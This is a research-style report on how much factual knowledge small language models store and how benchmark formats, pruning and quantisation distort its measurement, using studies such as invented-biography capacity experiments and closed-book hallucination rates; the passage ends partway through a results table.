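# World knowledge in small language models, and how fluent output distorts its measurement

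## What it means for a small language model to know something

A small language model is a text-generating program compact enough to run on a laptop or a phone. Like larger models, it can write grammatical, confident prose on almost any subject, whether or not it knows much about it. Its knowledge is hard to measure because its false sentences usually read as well as its true ones. In this report, world knowledge includes facts (who, what, when, where) as well as causal and physical knowledge, such as what leads to what and how objects and people behave.

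### Learning from the next word

Language models learn most of this by predicting the next word. A training program feeds the model the start of a text, and the model gives every possible next word a probability. The program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word a little more probable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this cycle in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* as guessing, checking and updating. The penalty for each word in the text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. Training lowers the total penalty over billions or trillions of words.

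Penalizing a model for mispredicting the next word teaches it different kinds of things. Predicting "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" takes grammar, predicting "faithfully" after "Yours" takes a sense of how letters end, and predicting "Berlin" after "the capital of Germany is" takes a fact. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) credit this training with giving models their knowledge of both language and the world.

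Nouns and verbs agree in nearly every sentence of the training text, while a given fact may appear only three times in the whole collection. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review research on the long tail, the very many facts that each appear only rarely in training text. They explain that a fact's expected effect on the parameters is proportional to how often the fact occurs. When a fact is rare, the model can often lower its penalty by favouring a likely generic continuation over the true one.

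The penalty does not measure truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. Mistakes in spelling and brackets disappear as models grow because both follow regular patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern that a model could use to predict it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, proved that this kind of training produces false statements even when every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier. Mix valid statements half and half with random errors, and label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If this classifier mislabels a share *m* of the mixture, the share of errors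 in the model's own writing obeys

error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which the authors argue is small after pre-training. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no classifier can tell right dates from wrong ones when they follow no pattern and never appeared in training. Arbitrary facts of this kind therefore have a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

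The floor does not depend on a model's design, and very large models show the same behaviour. DeepSeek-V3, with about 600 billion parameters, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it was told to answer only if it knew. A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer (abstention). Small models are further constrained by how many facts their parameters can hold.

### What counts as small

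Researchers have not agreed on how large a small language model can be. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met this definition. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a mobile game, sets the limit at 3 billion, while *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) extends it to 12 billion and occasionally 20 billion. In this report, small models have up to about 10 billion parameters, and mid-sized models have 10 to 40 billion.

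Running on a phone no longer establishes that a model is small, because engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits. The compressed models in *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) take up 0.33 gigabytes at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.33 gigabytes at 2 billion. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model, normally about 54 gigabytes, compressed to 3.9 gigabytes to fit on an iPhone. In the same year, Apple introduced an on-device model with 20 billion parameters that uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. The total is the better count for studying knowledge, since parameters unused in one request may still hold facts relevant to another. At the low end, TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* reported in August 2026 on a model of 28.9 million parameters that writes simple stories on a $10 chip.

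People accept the smaller size for practical reasons. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one of 70 to 175 billion. A local model also keeps health records or company documents on the user's own machine and works without a connection, according to *lm-Meter* (2025). Google's Chrome browser already ships with a small model for summarising text, according to *As We May Search* (2026). Apple (2025) recommends its 3-billion-parameter model to app developers for summarising, extracting and rewriting text, but warns that it "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

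### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Pre-training, which trains a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, produces a base model, which only continues text. Suppose the Jubilee Bridge, a minor road bridge in an English market town, opened in 1935, and a handful of web pages mention it. If a base model is given the question "In what year did the Jubilee Bridge open?", it may supply a year or write four more quiz questions, since both are likely continuations.

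Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one, which treats the question as a request. Apple took a typical approach, first training its models on example responses, some written by people, and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of response human judges prefer. Graders favoured the result over the earlier version by 16 to 9. Most of a model's facts come from pre-training, while a chatbot's helpful, assured manner is largely added later, so that manner is little indication of how many facts the model knows.

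The later training also changes what a model does when it lacks a fact, but not always in the same direction. Badhe and colleagues describe tuned models that hedge or decline to answer obscure questions to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues instead stress that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so tuning for benchmark scores produces a model that guesses.

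### Three ways to score an answer

The free-answer format is the closest to ordinary use. The model writes a reply, and a grader marks it right, wrong or declined. If the aim is to test the model's own knowledge, the test is closed-book, meaning the model has no documents or search to draw on. All three counts matter because models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they decline instead of answering wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but their hallucination rates are about 99% and 33%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

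Free answers are hard to grade because one fact can be worded many ways. "1935", "the spring of 1935" and "the year of George V's silver jubilee" are all correct for the bridge. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a second language model the reference answer and had it decide only whether the reply matched. On difficult mathematics problems, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with rule-based grading, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice results for the tested model on the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because the model picked correct options for problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

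Multiple choice avoids the grading problem by listing the options and asking for a letter. But a model can then score by blind guessing, and this chance level is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, so a score of 40% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing 20%. This formula assumes the options contain no clues to the answer, but they often do. Anyone who remembers the dates of royal jubilees can pick the bridge's year out of 1928, 1935, 1948 and 1962. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer options of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, while hiding the questions themselves. It chose correctly 39% of the time, which under the formula would correspond to knowing 19% of the answers.

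In likelihood scoring, the evaluator takes several candidate texts, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the words of each, and counts the item correct if the true text has the highest total. The model doesn't have to write anything, but it can still get some items right by chance. The method suits base models, which have not learned to respond to questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it is more common for these models, whereas evaluators usually grade tuned models on what they write. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, uses likelihood scoring for base models and written answers for tuned ones.

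Each extra word lowers a text's total log-probability, which favours short options, so evaluators often divide the total by length. More seriously, the method compares only the listed candidates. Suppose the correct answer is 1935, and a model gives it a probability of 2%, each of the three listed alternatives 0.5%, and 1977, which is not listed, 6%. Likelihood scoring counts the item as correct, though the model's most probable free answer would be 1977.

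The format of a test can decide its result, especially for small models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of scoring 26 base models of 2 billion parameters each. They checked whether scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Scoring full answer texts by likelihood won 76% of its pairwise comparisons on these criteria, and lettered multiple choice won 20%, which fits earlier findings that models of this size have not yet learned the multiple-choice format. Among three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap shrank to 61% against 38%. Two complete set-ups, which differed in format and in several details of how scores were calculated, ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

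### What may lie behind one answer

A model might answer the question about the Jubilee Bridge with "1935" or "1962". Neither answer by itself shows where it came from.

| Reply | What may lie behind it | In the case of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Recalled | The training text gave the year, and the model produces it however the question is worded |
| Right | Inferred | The model has stored that the bridge and the town's bypass opened together, and that the bypass opened in 1935 |
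| Right | Guessed from surface cues | "Jubilee" suggests a royal jubilee, and 1935 suits an English road bridge |
| Right | Memorised from the test | The quiz question and its answer were in the training data |
| Wrong | Never encoded | The year was missing from the training text, or too rare to leave a trace |
| Wrong | Encoded but not recalled | The model can complete the sentence from the town's history page but fails on a plain question |
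| Wrong | Graded wrongly | The model wrote "spring 1935" and the grading program accepted only "1935", or the answer key has the wrong year |

Recall and inference both draw on stored facts about the bridge, whereas the surface guess relies on a pattern in names and fails when a Jubilee Bridge commemorates something else. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may be responding to a Swedish-sounding name. To isolate the second case, they invented people about whom no model could have stored anything, and found thousands of answers that stayed stable across rewordings. They also inspected 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, because it completed them correctly.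 For 510 of these, the model had probably relied on such cues. The models are old, so the proportion may not carry over to current ones, but a correct completion still doesn't prove recall.

Test questions also end up in training data, and Badhe and colleagues warn that the overlap grows as models scale. A model that has memorised a quiz question about when a town's bridge opened has, in a limited sense, stored the year. It may still fail when someone words the question differently or asks which bridge the town opened in 1935.

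Wrong answers also need careful interpretation, because each cause has a different remedy. If the model never stored a year, only more training or an outside source can supply it. If the model stored the year but does not produce it, a different prompt may help. Badhe and colleagues describe rare facts that appear only when the prompt closely imitates the original training context, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that such retrieval failures account for many errors that look like missing knowledge. Grading mistakes require fixing the test, and they occur easily with small models. *Less Is More* lists replies that break off midway or put unrequested formatting around the requested data, which an automatic grader may reject regardless of their content.

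### Which knowledge, and by what measure

What counts as knowledge in a language model is open to dispute. Much research has counted a fact as known if the model correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asks whether that is enough when rewording the sentence can change the answer. It also asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. The philosophers and computer scientists it surveyed preferred different definitions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds no clear account of what such knowledge would be, and proposes one based on the tacit knowledge that philosophers attribute to speakers of a language.

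Researchers can evaluate a small model's knowledge without settling what it means for the model to know something, provided they specify four things. The first is the kind of knowledge, since capitals, the opening years of minor bridges and the behaviour of a dropped glass are different cases. The second is the standard of reliability, which could be one correct reply or correct replies under every reasonable wording. The third is the model's size, because "small" covers a more than tenfold range, and the fourth is the scoring method. They can then replace "Do small models know history?" with a question that has a numerical answer. For example, they could measure how many of a thousand minor bridges' opening years an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters gives correctly in free-form, closed-book answers to several wordings of each question, and how often it declines to answer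 the rest.

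## Controlled experiments on how many facts a small model can hold

Testing a finished model on facts such as the opening years of minor bridges shows which ones it gets right, but not how often each fact appeared in the training text or whether the model could have held more facts. To find that out, researchers train models themselves. Some use invented facts, so that they know exactly how much there was to learn. Others count how often real facts occur in the training text, or shrink a trained model and see which abilities fail first.

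### Counting the bits in invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, and used the location of the employer's headquarters as the place of work. It then stated these facts in six English sentences, each with 50 possible wordings. They trained models of 1 million to about 500 million parameters on only these biographies.

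Random choice makes the facts countable. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits. An employer, one of 263, takes 8 bits, and a birth date, one of 67,200, takes 16. With 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 2 pronouns, one person's facts come to

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

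The name adds a few more, because the model must also store which of 160 million possible names are in use.

A model gets partial credit for partly knowing a fact. If it gives the right employer a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 7 of the 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up this credit over all the facts and divided the total by the number of parameters. They ignored the filler around the facts, since predicting a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance" takes no knowledge of the person.

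When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The number and width of a model's layers had little effect on this capacity. If the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of them. After training on biographies with varied wording and then on questions about half of the people, models answered questions about the other half almost as well as they completed the original sentences. If each person had only one fixed biography, models stored almost as many bits but could answer hardly any questions.

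An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, describing 100 million other invented people who each appeared less than once on average, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a further factor of 20. At 300 exposures, it was still a third of the capacity reached at 100 exposures without junk. Junk that repeated the same thousand biographies many times did not reduce capacity. Putting a special symbol in front of each useful biography, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

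The table applies these ratios to a model with 1 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest one in the experiments.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Bits in a 1-billion-parameter model | Invented people it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 2 billion | About 40 million |
| The same model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 700 million | About 14 million |
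| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 1 billion | About 20 million |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | 0.05 | 50 million | About 1 million |

Two billion bits is 250 megabytes, an eighth of the space the model takes up at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Filling that capacity would require training on about 2 trillion words of biographies alone, since the paper's sample biography has 54 words and the model would need 1,000 exposures for each of 40 million people.

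Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models that use only some of their parameters for each word. One design used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity per parameter, counting all of them, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. This supports judging such models, including Apple's, by their total number of parameters.

### Could 7 billion parameters hold Wikipedia?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters has room for 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and, after removing overlaps, at most another 16 billion in textbooks.

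That belief amounts to about 0.7 bits per word, a density they did not measure. Their sample biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that rate, Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold 18 billion bits, too many for the model. Real articles repeat one another and spend many words on explanation, so the lower figure may be right, but the comparison is close enough that the density would have to be measured. The comparison also applies only to a model whose training presents every fact about a thousand times, in varied wording and with little else competing for space, and no general-purpose model is trained that way.

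### Why other estimates differ

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted whole facts instead of bits. They used a table of real companies, with entries such as founding date and legal representative, and counted a fact as memorised if the model reproduced the entry exactly. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could memorise at least 95%. Capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models memorised almost nothing accurately, and the gains from further passes levelled off only at about 1,000.

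They then turned to Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. Extrapolating from the linear trend they found there, they estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to memorise the whole database in 100 passes through the data. At the same rate, a 1-billion-parameter model would hold 15 million facts, a thousandth of the database.

This forecast is much more pessimistic than the one about Wikipedia. The two concern different collections and different amounts of repetition, but redundancy may explain part of the difference. A person who knows that a company's representative is Lidong Zhang also knows which company Lidong Zhang represents. But when Lu and colleagues trained models on both directions of the same facts, the models needed as much capacity as they did for two unrelated sets of facts. Differences between two companies' longitudes also took as much capacity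 as unrelated facts, although they can be calculated from the longitudes. Only closely matched entries, such as a company's type and its type code, were easier to store together. Counting the distinct information in an encyclopaedia may therefore underestimate the space a model needs to store it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure by training models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on meaningless data, random strings of 64 symbols. Each symbol was one of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per symbol and 704 per string. They subtracted the bits still needed to reconstruct each string with the model's help from its 704 bits, and counted the difference as memorised. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised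 the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The experimental designs suggest why the figure for random strings, 3.6 bits per parameter, is higher than the 2 bits for biographies. Every symbol of a random string counts towards the total, and there is no grammar to learn. A model trained on biographies uses some of its parameters to learn English sentences, which don't count. It must also connect a name to a birth date across 50 different wordings, whereas a model can reproduce a random string by continuing it from its beginning. The 3.6 bits are closer to a limit on raw storage, and the 2 bits to a limit on facts in a usable form. For a 1-billion-parameter model, these limits are 450 and 250 megabytes.

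Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Given more text, the models retained less about particular passages and more of the patterns the passages shared. Current small models train on far more text than would fill their capacity. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

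### What invented facts leave out

In invented biographies, each name belongs to one person, each fact has one value, and every fact in a set appears about equally often. None of this holds for the Jubilee Bridge. Several bridges share the name, local websites may disagree about the year, and the date may be in a different paragraph from the bridge's name.

Real facts are also connected, so a model can partly guess some of them, such as a nationality from a surname or a degree from a job title. Storing these facts should take fewer bits than the formula assumes. Facts that hold only at a certain time or place should take more. Nobody has a way to count the bits of knowledge in a natural paragraph, which is why researchers invented the biographies.

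A partial test suggests that the 2-bit ratio roughly holds for less uniform text. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times in realistic prose. Capacity fell slightly, and small models lost more, perhaps because they had trouble with the more varied sentences. But the rewrites still described only invented people with the same few attributes. The biography experiments measure the most a model can store under good conditions, and they cannot show how much less it will store when trained on ordinary text.

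### Counting real facts in the training text

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, a smaller and a larger version of each of four designs, on the same 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of natural text from English Wikipedia. They then counted how often each fact appeared in the text, recording a mention whenever its two parts, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing", occurred in the same sentence. They tested each fact by scoring the likelihood of each answer in a list of candidates.

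Model size mattered mainly for the rarer facts. In the Llama design, going from 208 to 360 million parameters raised accuracy on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions from 29.1% to 32.7%, while accuracy on more frequent facts fell from 88.7% to 85.4%. All four designs gained between 2.4 and 3.7 percentage points on the rarer facts, but only two gained on the frequent ones and the other two lost accuracy.

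Christoph and colleagues summarised the results with a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer after *x* mentions:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^α

A higher α means that a model learns more from each mention. It was 0.103 for the smaller Llama model and 0.120 for the larger. On this curve, the smaller model needs about 240 mentions to reach 50% accuracy, and the larger one needs about 110. These numbers are rough because the curve fits common facts poorly, predicting only 57% accuracy for the smaller model at 1,000 mentions. The curve starts at 12% for facts with no mentions, which reflects guessing among the candidates, inference from other facts, and mentions that the count missed.

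Models score lower when they have to write their own answers. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of educational web pages. They took questions from two standard sets, searched the collection for pages containing each answer, and used another language model to check that the page actually answered the question. About two thirds of the questions passed. On those from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters gave the exact reference answer 20% to 25% of the time. They were more than twice as accurate on answers found in more than 50 documents as on answers found in 1 to 5. The one model tested on questions whose answers the search had not found was right about 1% of the time.

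These results are good evidence that an answer's presence in the training text does not mean the model will produce it. The result for the smallest nanochat model, which has 561 million parameters, is harder to interpret. It got less than 1% right, and frequency made no difference. *NanoKnow* suggests that a model this small lacks the capacity to memorise. But when the researchers put the answer passage in the prompt, the model still got only 2% to 3% right, while the larger models got about half. Since it could rarely copy an answer from a passage, this test cannot show how much it has stored. Christoph and colleagues found plenty of facts in even smaller models, using a test that did not require the models to write anything.

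*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between a fact's frequency and the model's recall of it appeared in several languages from the first stages of training and grew stronger with time. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout pre-training, and that it could forget even facts with more than 1,000 mentions. Lu and colleagues saw the same forgetting under controlled conditions, where facts learned later overwrote earlier ones. A model has few chances to relearn a fact that appears on only a handful of pages, such as the opening year of a little-known bridge.

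### When repetition is not enough

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that more training hardly helps under some conditions, even though every pass through the text adds exposures. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, the models learned almost none of them. Accuracy began to climb only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

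The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store all 320,000 biographies. If they held about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they totaled about 15 million bits, and a model of that size could store about 140 million. The researchers kept biographies at 20% of the training data and trained until each had appeared about 3,000 times, which is enough by the usual standard, but accuracy was still near zero.

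Their explanation is competition. A model with limited capacity does best to spend it wherever it lowers the total penalty most. Storing a fact saves an amount proportional to the fact's share of the text. Spending the same capacity on web text, on grammar or common phrases for instance, also lowers the penalty, but each further unit helps less than the one before. Suppose the penalty on web text falls with model size *M* as C + A/*M*^α. One more unit of capacity then saves αA/*M*^(α+1), and a fact is worth storing only if it saves more than that. The frequency a fact must reach is therefore

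*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1)

The measured α was about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. Gu, Lyu and colleagues observed 1.15 when they trained models on biographies of varying frequency. At that exponent, a fact must be about 14 times as common for a model a tenth the size to store it. The observed exponent also fits the Wikipedia experiment fairly well. It predicts that the smaller of the two Llama models needs 1.9 times as many mentions as the larger, and the fitted curve gives 2.2.

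The theory concerns a fact's share of the training text, which does not change when training continues on the same mixture. It also predicts that removing some facts can help, because the remaining ones become more common. The researchers tested this with the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy on 1.28 million biographies was near zero. Keeping a random 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was still too rare, and accuracy was near zero again. In a similar experiment on real Wikipedia biographies, adding short versions that listed only name, birth date and occupation increased the number of facts learned up to 20-fold.

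Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, overcame most of the effect of junk once the useful facts had 1,000 exposures. The difference probably comes from what competed with the facts for capacity. Their junk described people who appeared too rarely to be learnable, so the model gained little by using capacity on it, whereas web text contains regularities that a model can always learn better with more capacity. Badhe and colleagues cite related work in which limited capacity pushed models towards learning rules, while larger models had room for individual facts.

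Christoph and colleagues saw accuracy rise gradually with frequency. The two findings are compatible if each fact has its own threshold, because averaging over many different thresholds produces a smooth curve. Gu, Lyu and colleagues expect thresholds to vary with difficulty in natural text. They also found that among released models of the same family, larger ones could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects. That comparison used Wikipedia page views in place of actual frequency counts, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

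### Learning fluency and facts separately

The contexts in which a fact appears matter, as well as how often it appears. *Stats or Facts*, a 2025 workshop paper, introduced a miniature language that separates fluency from facts. Each sentence has two slots for a fact, such as a country and its capital, and meaningless filler symbols that follow statistical rules in place of grammar. The full study, *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), used 100 facts, 10 sentence templates and a network of only four layers. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, then tested the models on facts placed in templates where those facts had not appeared during training.

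Every model eventually mastered the combinations of fact and template in its training data. Models trained on each fact in only one or two templates often failed on new combinations. Depending on how the templates differed, they produced the wrong fact, broke the statistical rules, or both. Fluency and factual recall can therefore fail independently, even in a model that learned both from the same next-word predictions. For some sets of templates, no amount of further training fixed these failures. More variety in the templates slowed the learning of facts at first but gave better results in the end, so models trained briefly did best with moderate variety.

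The miniature language has three filler symbols and far simpler rules than English grammar. The experiment shows that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, but not how often this happens in real small models. It also suggests that a model would learn less from ten copies of one sentence about the Jubilee Bridge than from ten differently worded mentions.

### Pruning a trained model

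Shrinking a trained model offers another kind of control, because the original and smaller versions share the same training. Pruning does this by removing parameters, either one at a time or in whole blocks. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used pruning to compare facts stored in the parameters with information supplied in the prompt. They pruned models of up to 33 billion parameters and tested them on closed-book questions, questions with a helpful passage, and questions with a passage that contradicted the truth. In the last case, a model had to follow the passage to give the required answer.

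The models could lose 30% to 40% of their parameters before their closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% in relative terms. With a helpful passage the limit was 50% to 60%, and with a contradictory one it was about 70%. Models trained separately at different sizes showed the same pattern. With fewer parameters, the models' recall of facts declined before their ability to use a supplied text. These models were mostly larger than today's small models and trained on much less text per parameter, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

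Later experiments with smaller models gave partly similar results. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, narrowed the layers of two base models, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B. Scores on the MMLU exam questions fell steadily, while scores on a test of following simple instructions rose from 10.4% to 15.2% in the 1B model and from 9.4% to 13.1% in the 3B. The instruction scores started very low because the models had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. The gains also depended on the rule for choosing which parts to remove, and three other rules wrecked the 1B model after only 10% pruning.

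Martra found that as MMLU scores fell, scores rose on a version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Martra attributes the rise to how the test is scored, not to any gain in truthfulness. Judged by that test alone, a model that was losing knowledge would have seemed to be getting more reliable.

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found the opposite order in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. After 30% pruning, its instruction-following score dropped from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model could hardly produce answers in a required data format. Knowledge accuracy declined gradually and was still more than half its original level at 50% pruning. The ability to predict ordinary text lasted longest.

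The results conflict less than they appear to, because Jin and colleagues tested whether a model could find or learn something in its prompt, while the 2026 experiment tested whether it followed instructions about form. Martra's base models had little ability to follow instructions to begin with, so they had much less of it to lose than the tuned model did. The later result also means that researchers who give a pruned model a closed-book test can mistake a failure to answer in the expected form for missing knowledge.

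Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated that problem in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both in free form and in multiple choice, removed half of the parameters in most of its layers, and asked again. For 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer wrote it. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically fallen from most probable to third or fourth. Across all the languages, pruning reduced the accuracy of the model's most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

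Pruning made the model less likely to give these answers but did not erase them. The stored fact is still of little use to a person asking the question, because picking the right answer out of ten samples requires already knowing it. Strict grading also exaggerates some losses. Asked when explorers discovered the Azores, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which the test marked wrong although it is true, only less precise. Wen and colleagues add that smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to pick the answer from a list too, so the finding that facts survive pruning applies least to the smallest models.

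Fluent output is a poor guide to whether pruning has damaged a model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed whole layers and checked for repetitive or garbled text, a familiar sign of overpruning. In some Qwen and Llama models, performance on mathematics and coding dropped sharply while the text stayed largely normal.

### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

Quantisation compresses larger models to fit onto phones by storing each parameter less precisely. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from 16 to 8 bits per parameter had almost no effect on how much knowledge a model stored, even when it was filled to capacity, but going to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge by more than half.

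Quantization does less damage to released models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using three common quantization methods. At 8 bits, where they tested only two of the methods, recall of simple facts stayed close to that of the original models. At 4 bits, it dropped modestly with all three methods, and the smaller Qwen model lost more than the larger. Recall tended to drop most for the kinds of fact that a model already answered unreliably, such as who someone's parents are.

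Both studies used one of the same methods, so the method alone does not explain why the invented biographies fared so much worse. Spare capacity may explain the difference. The biography models held as many facts as they could, whereas a model trained on ordinary text stores its common facts with room to spare. If so, a test of well-known facts will make 4-bit compression look safer for rare facts than it is.

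Wang and colleagues did not test models below 4 bits per parameter, but some models for phones use fewer. PrismML's 27-billion-parameter model, compressed to 3.9 gigabytes, has less than 1.2 bits per parameter, so it cannot hold 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, however long it was trained. Its file holds at most 31 billion bits, the capacity of an uncompressed model with about 16 billion parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's ratio.

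## Closed-book questions put to released models of different sizes

In March 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that reasons unusually well for its size. *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives it an overall score of 32, about twice that of its closest competitors below 10 billion parameters. The score combines ten tests, most of which measure reasoning, coding or office work. On AA-Omniscience, the company's closed-book test, the model answered 14.7% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 82%, which means that when it did not give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one rather than declining to answer.

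Qwen3.5 27B, a mid-sized model from the same family, shows a similar contrast. It scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). It scored 21% on AA-Omniscience.

Closed-book scores of released models are harder to interpret than the results of controlled experiments, partly because some models guess where others decline.

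### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* explains, the test has 6,000 questions, which an AI program generated from academic and industry sources. They cover six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. A model gains a point for each right answer and loses a point for each wrong one, while declining costs nothing:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

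Qwen3.5 9B got 880 questions right. Of the remaining 5,120, it answered 4,221 wrongly, which gives the hallucination rate of 82%. It declined or only partly answered the other 899. Its index is 100 × (880 − 4,221) / 6,000, or about −56. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than any of the small models on the list.

The table gives the same breakdown for six models, calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

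| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 67% | −31 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 91% | 1% | −83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 38% | 54% | −30 |
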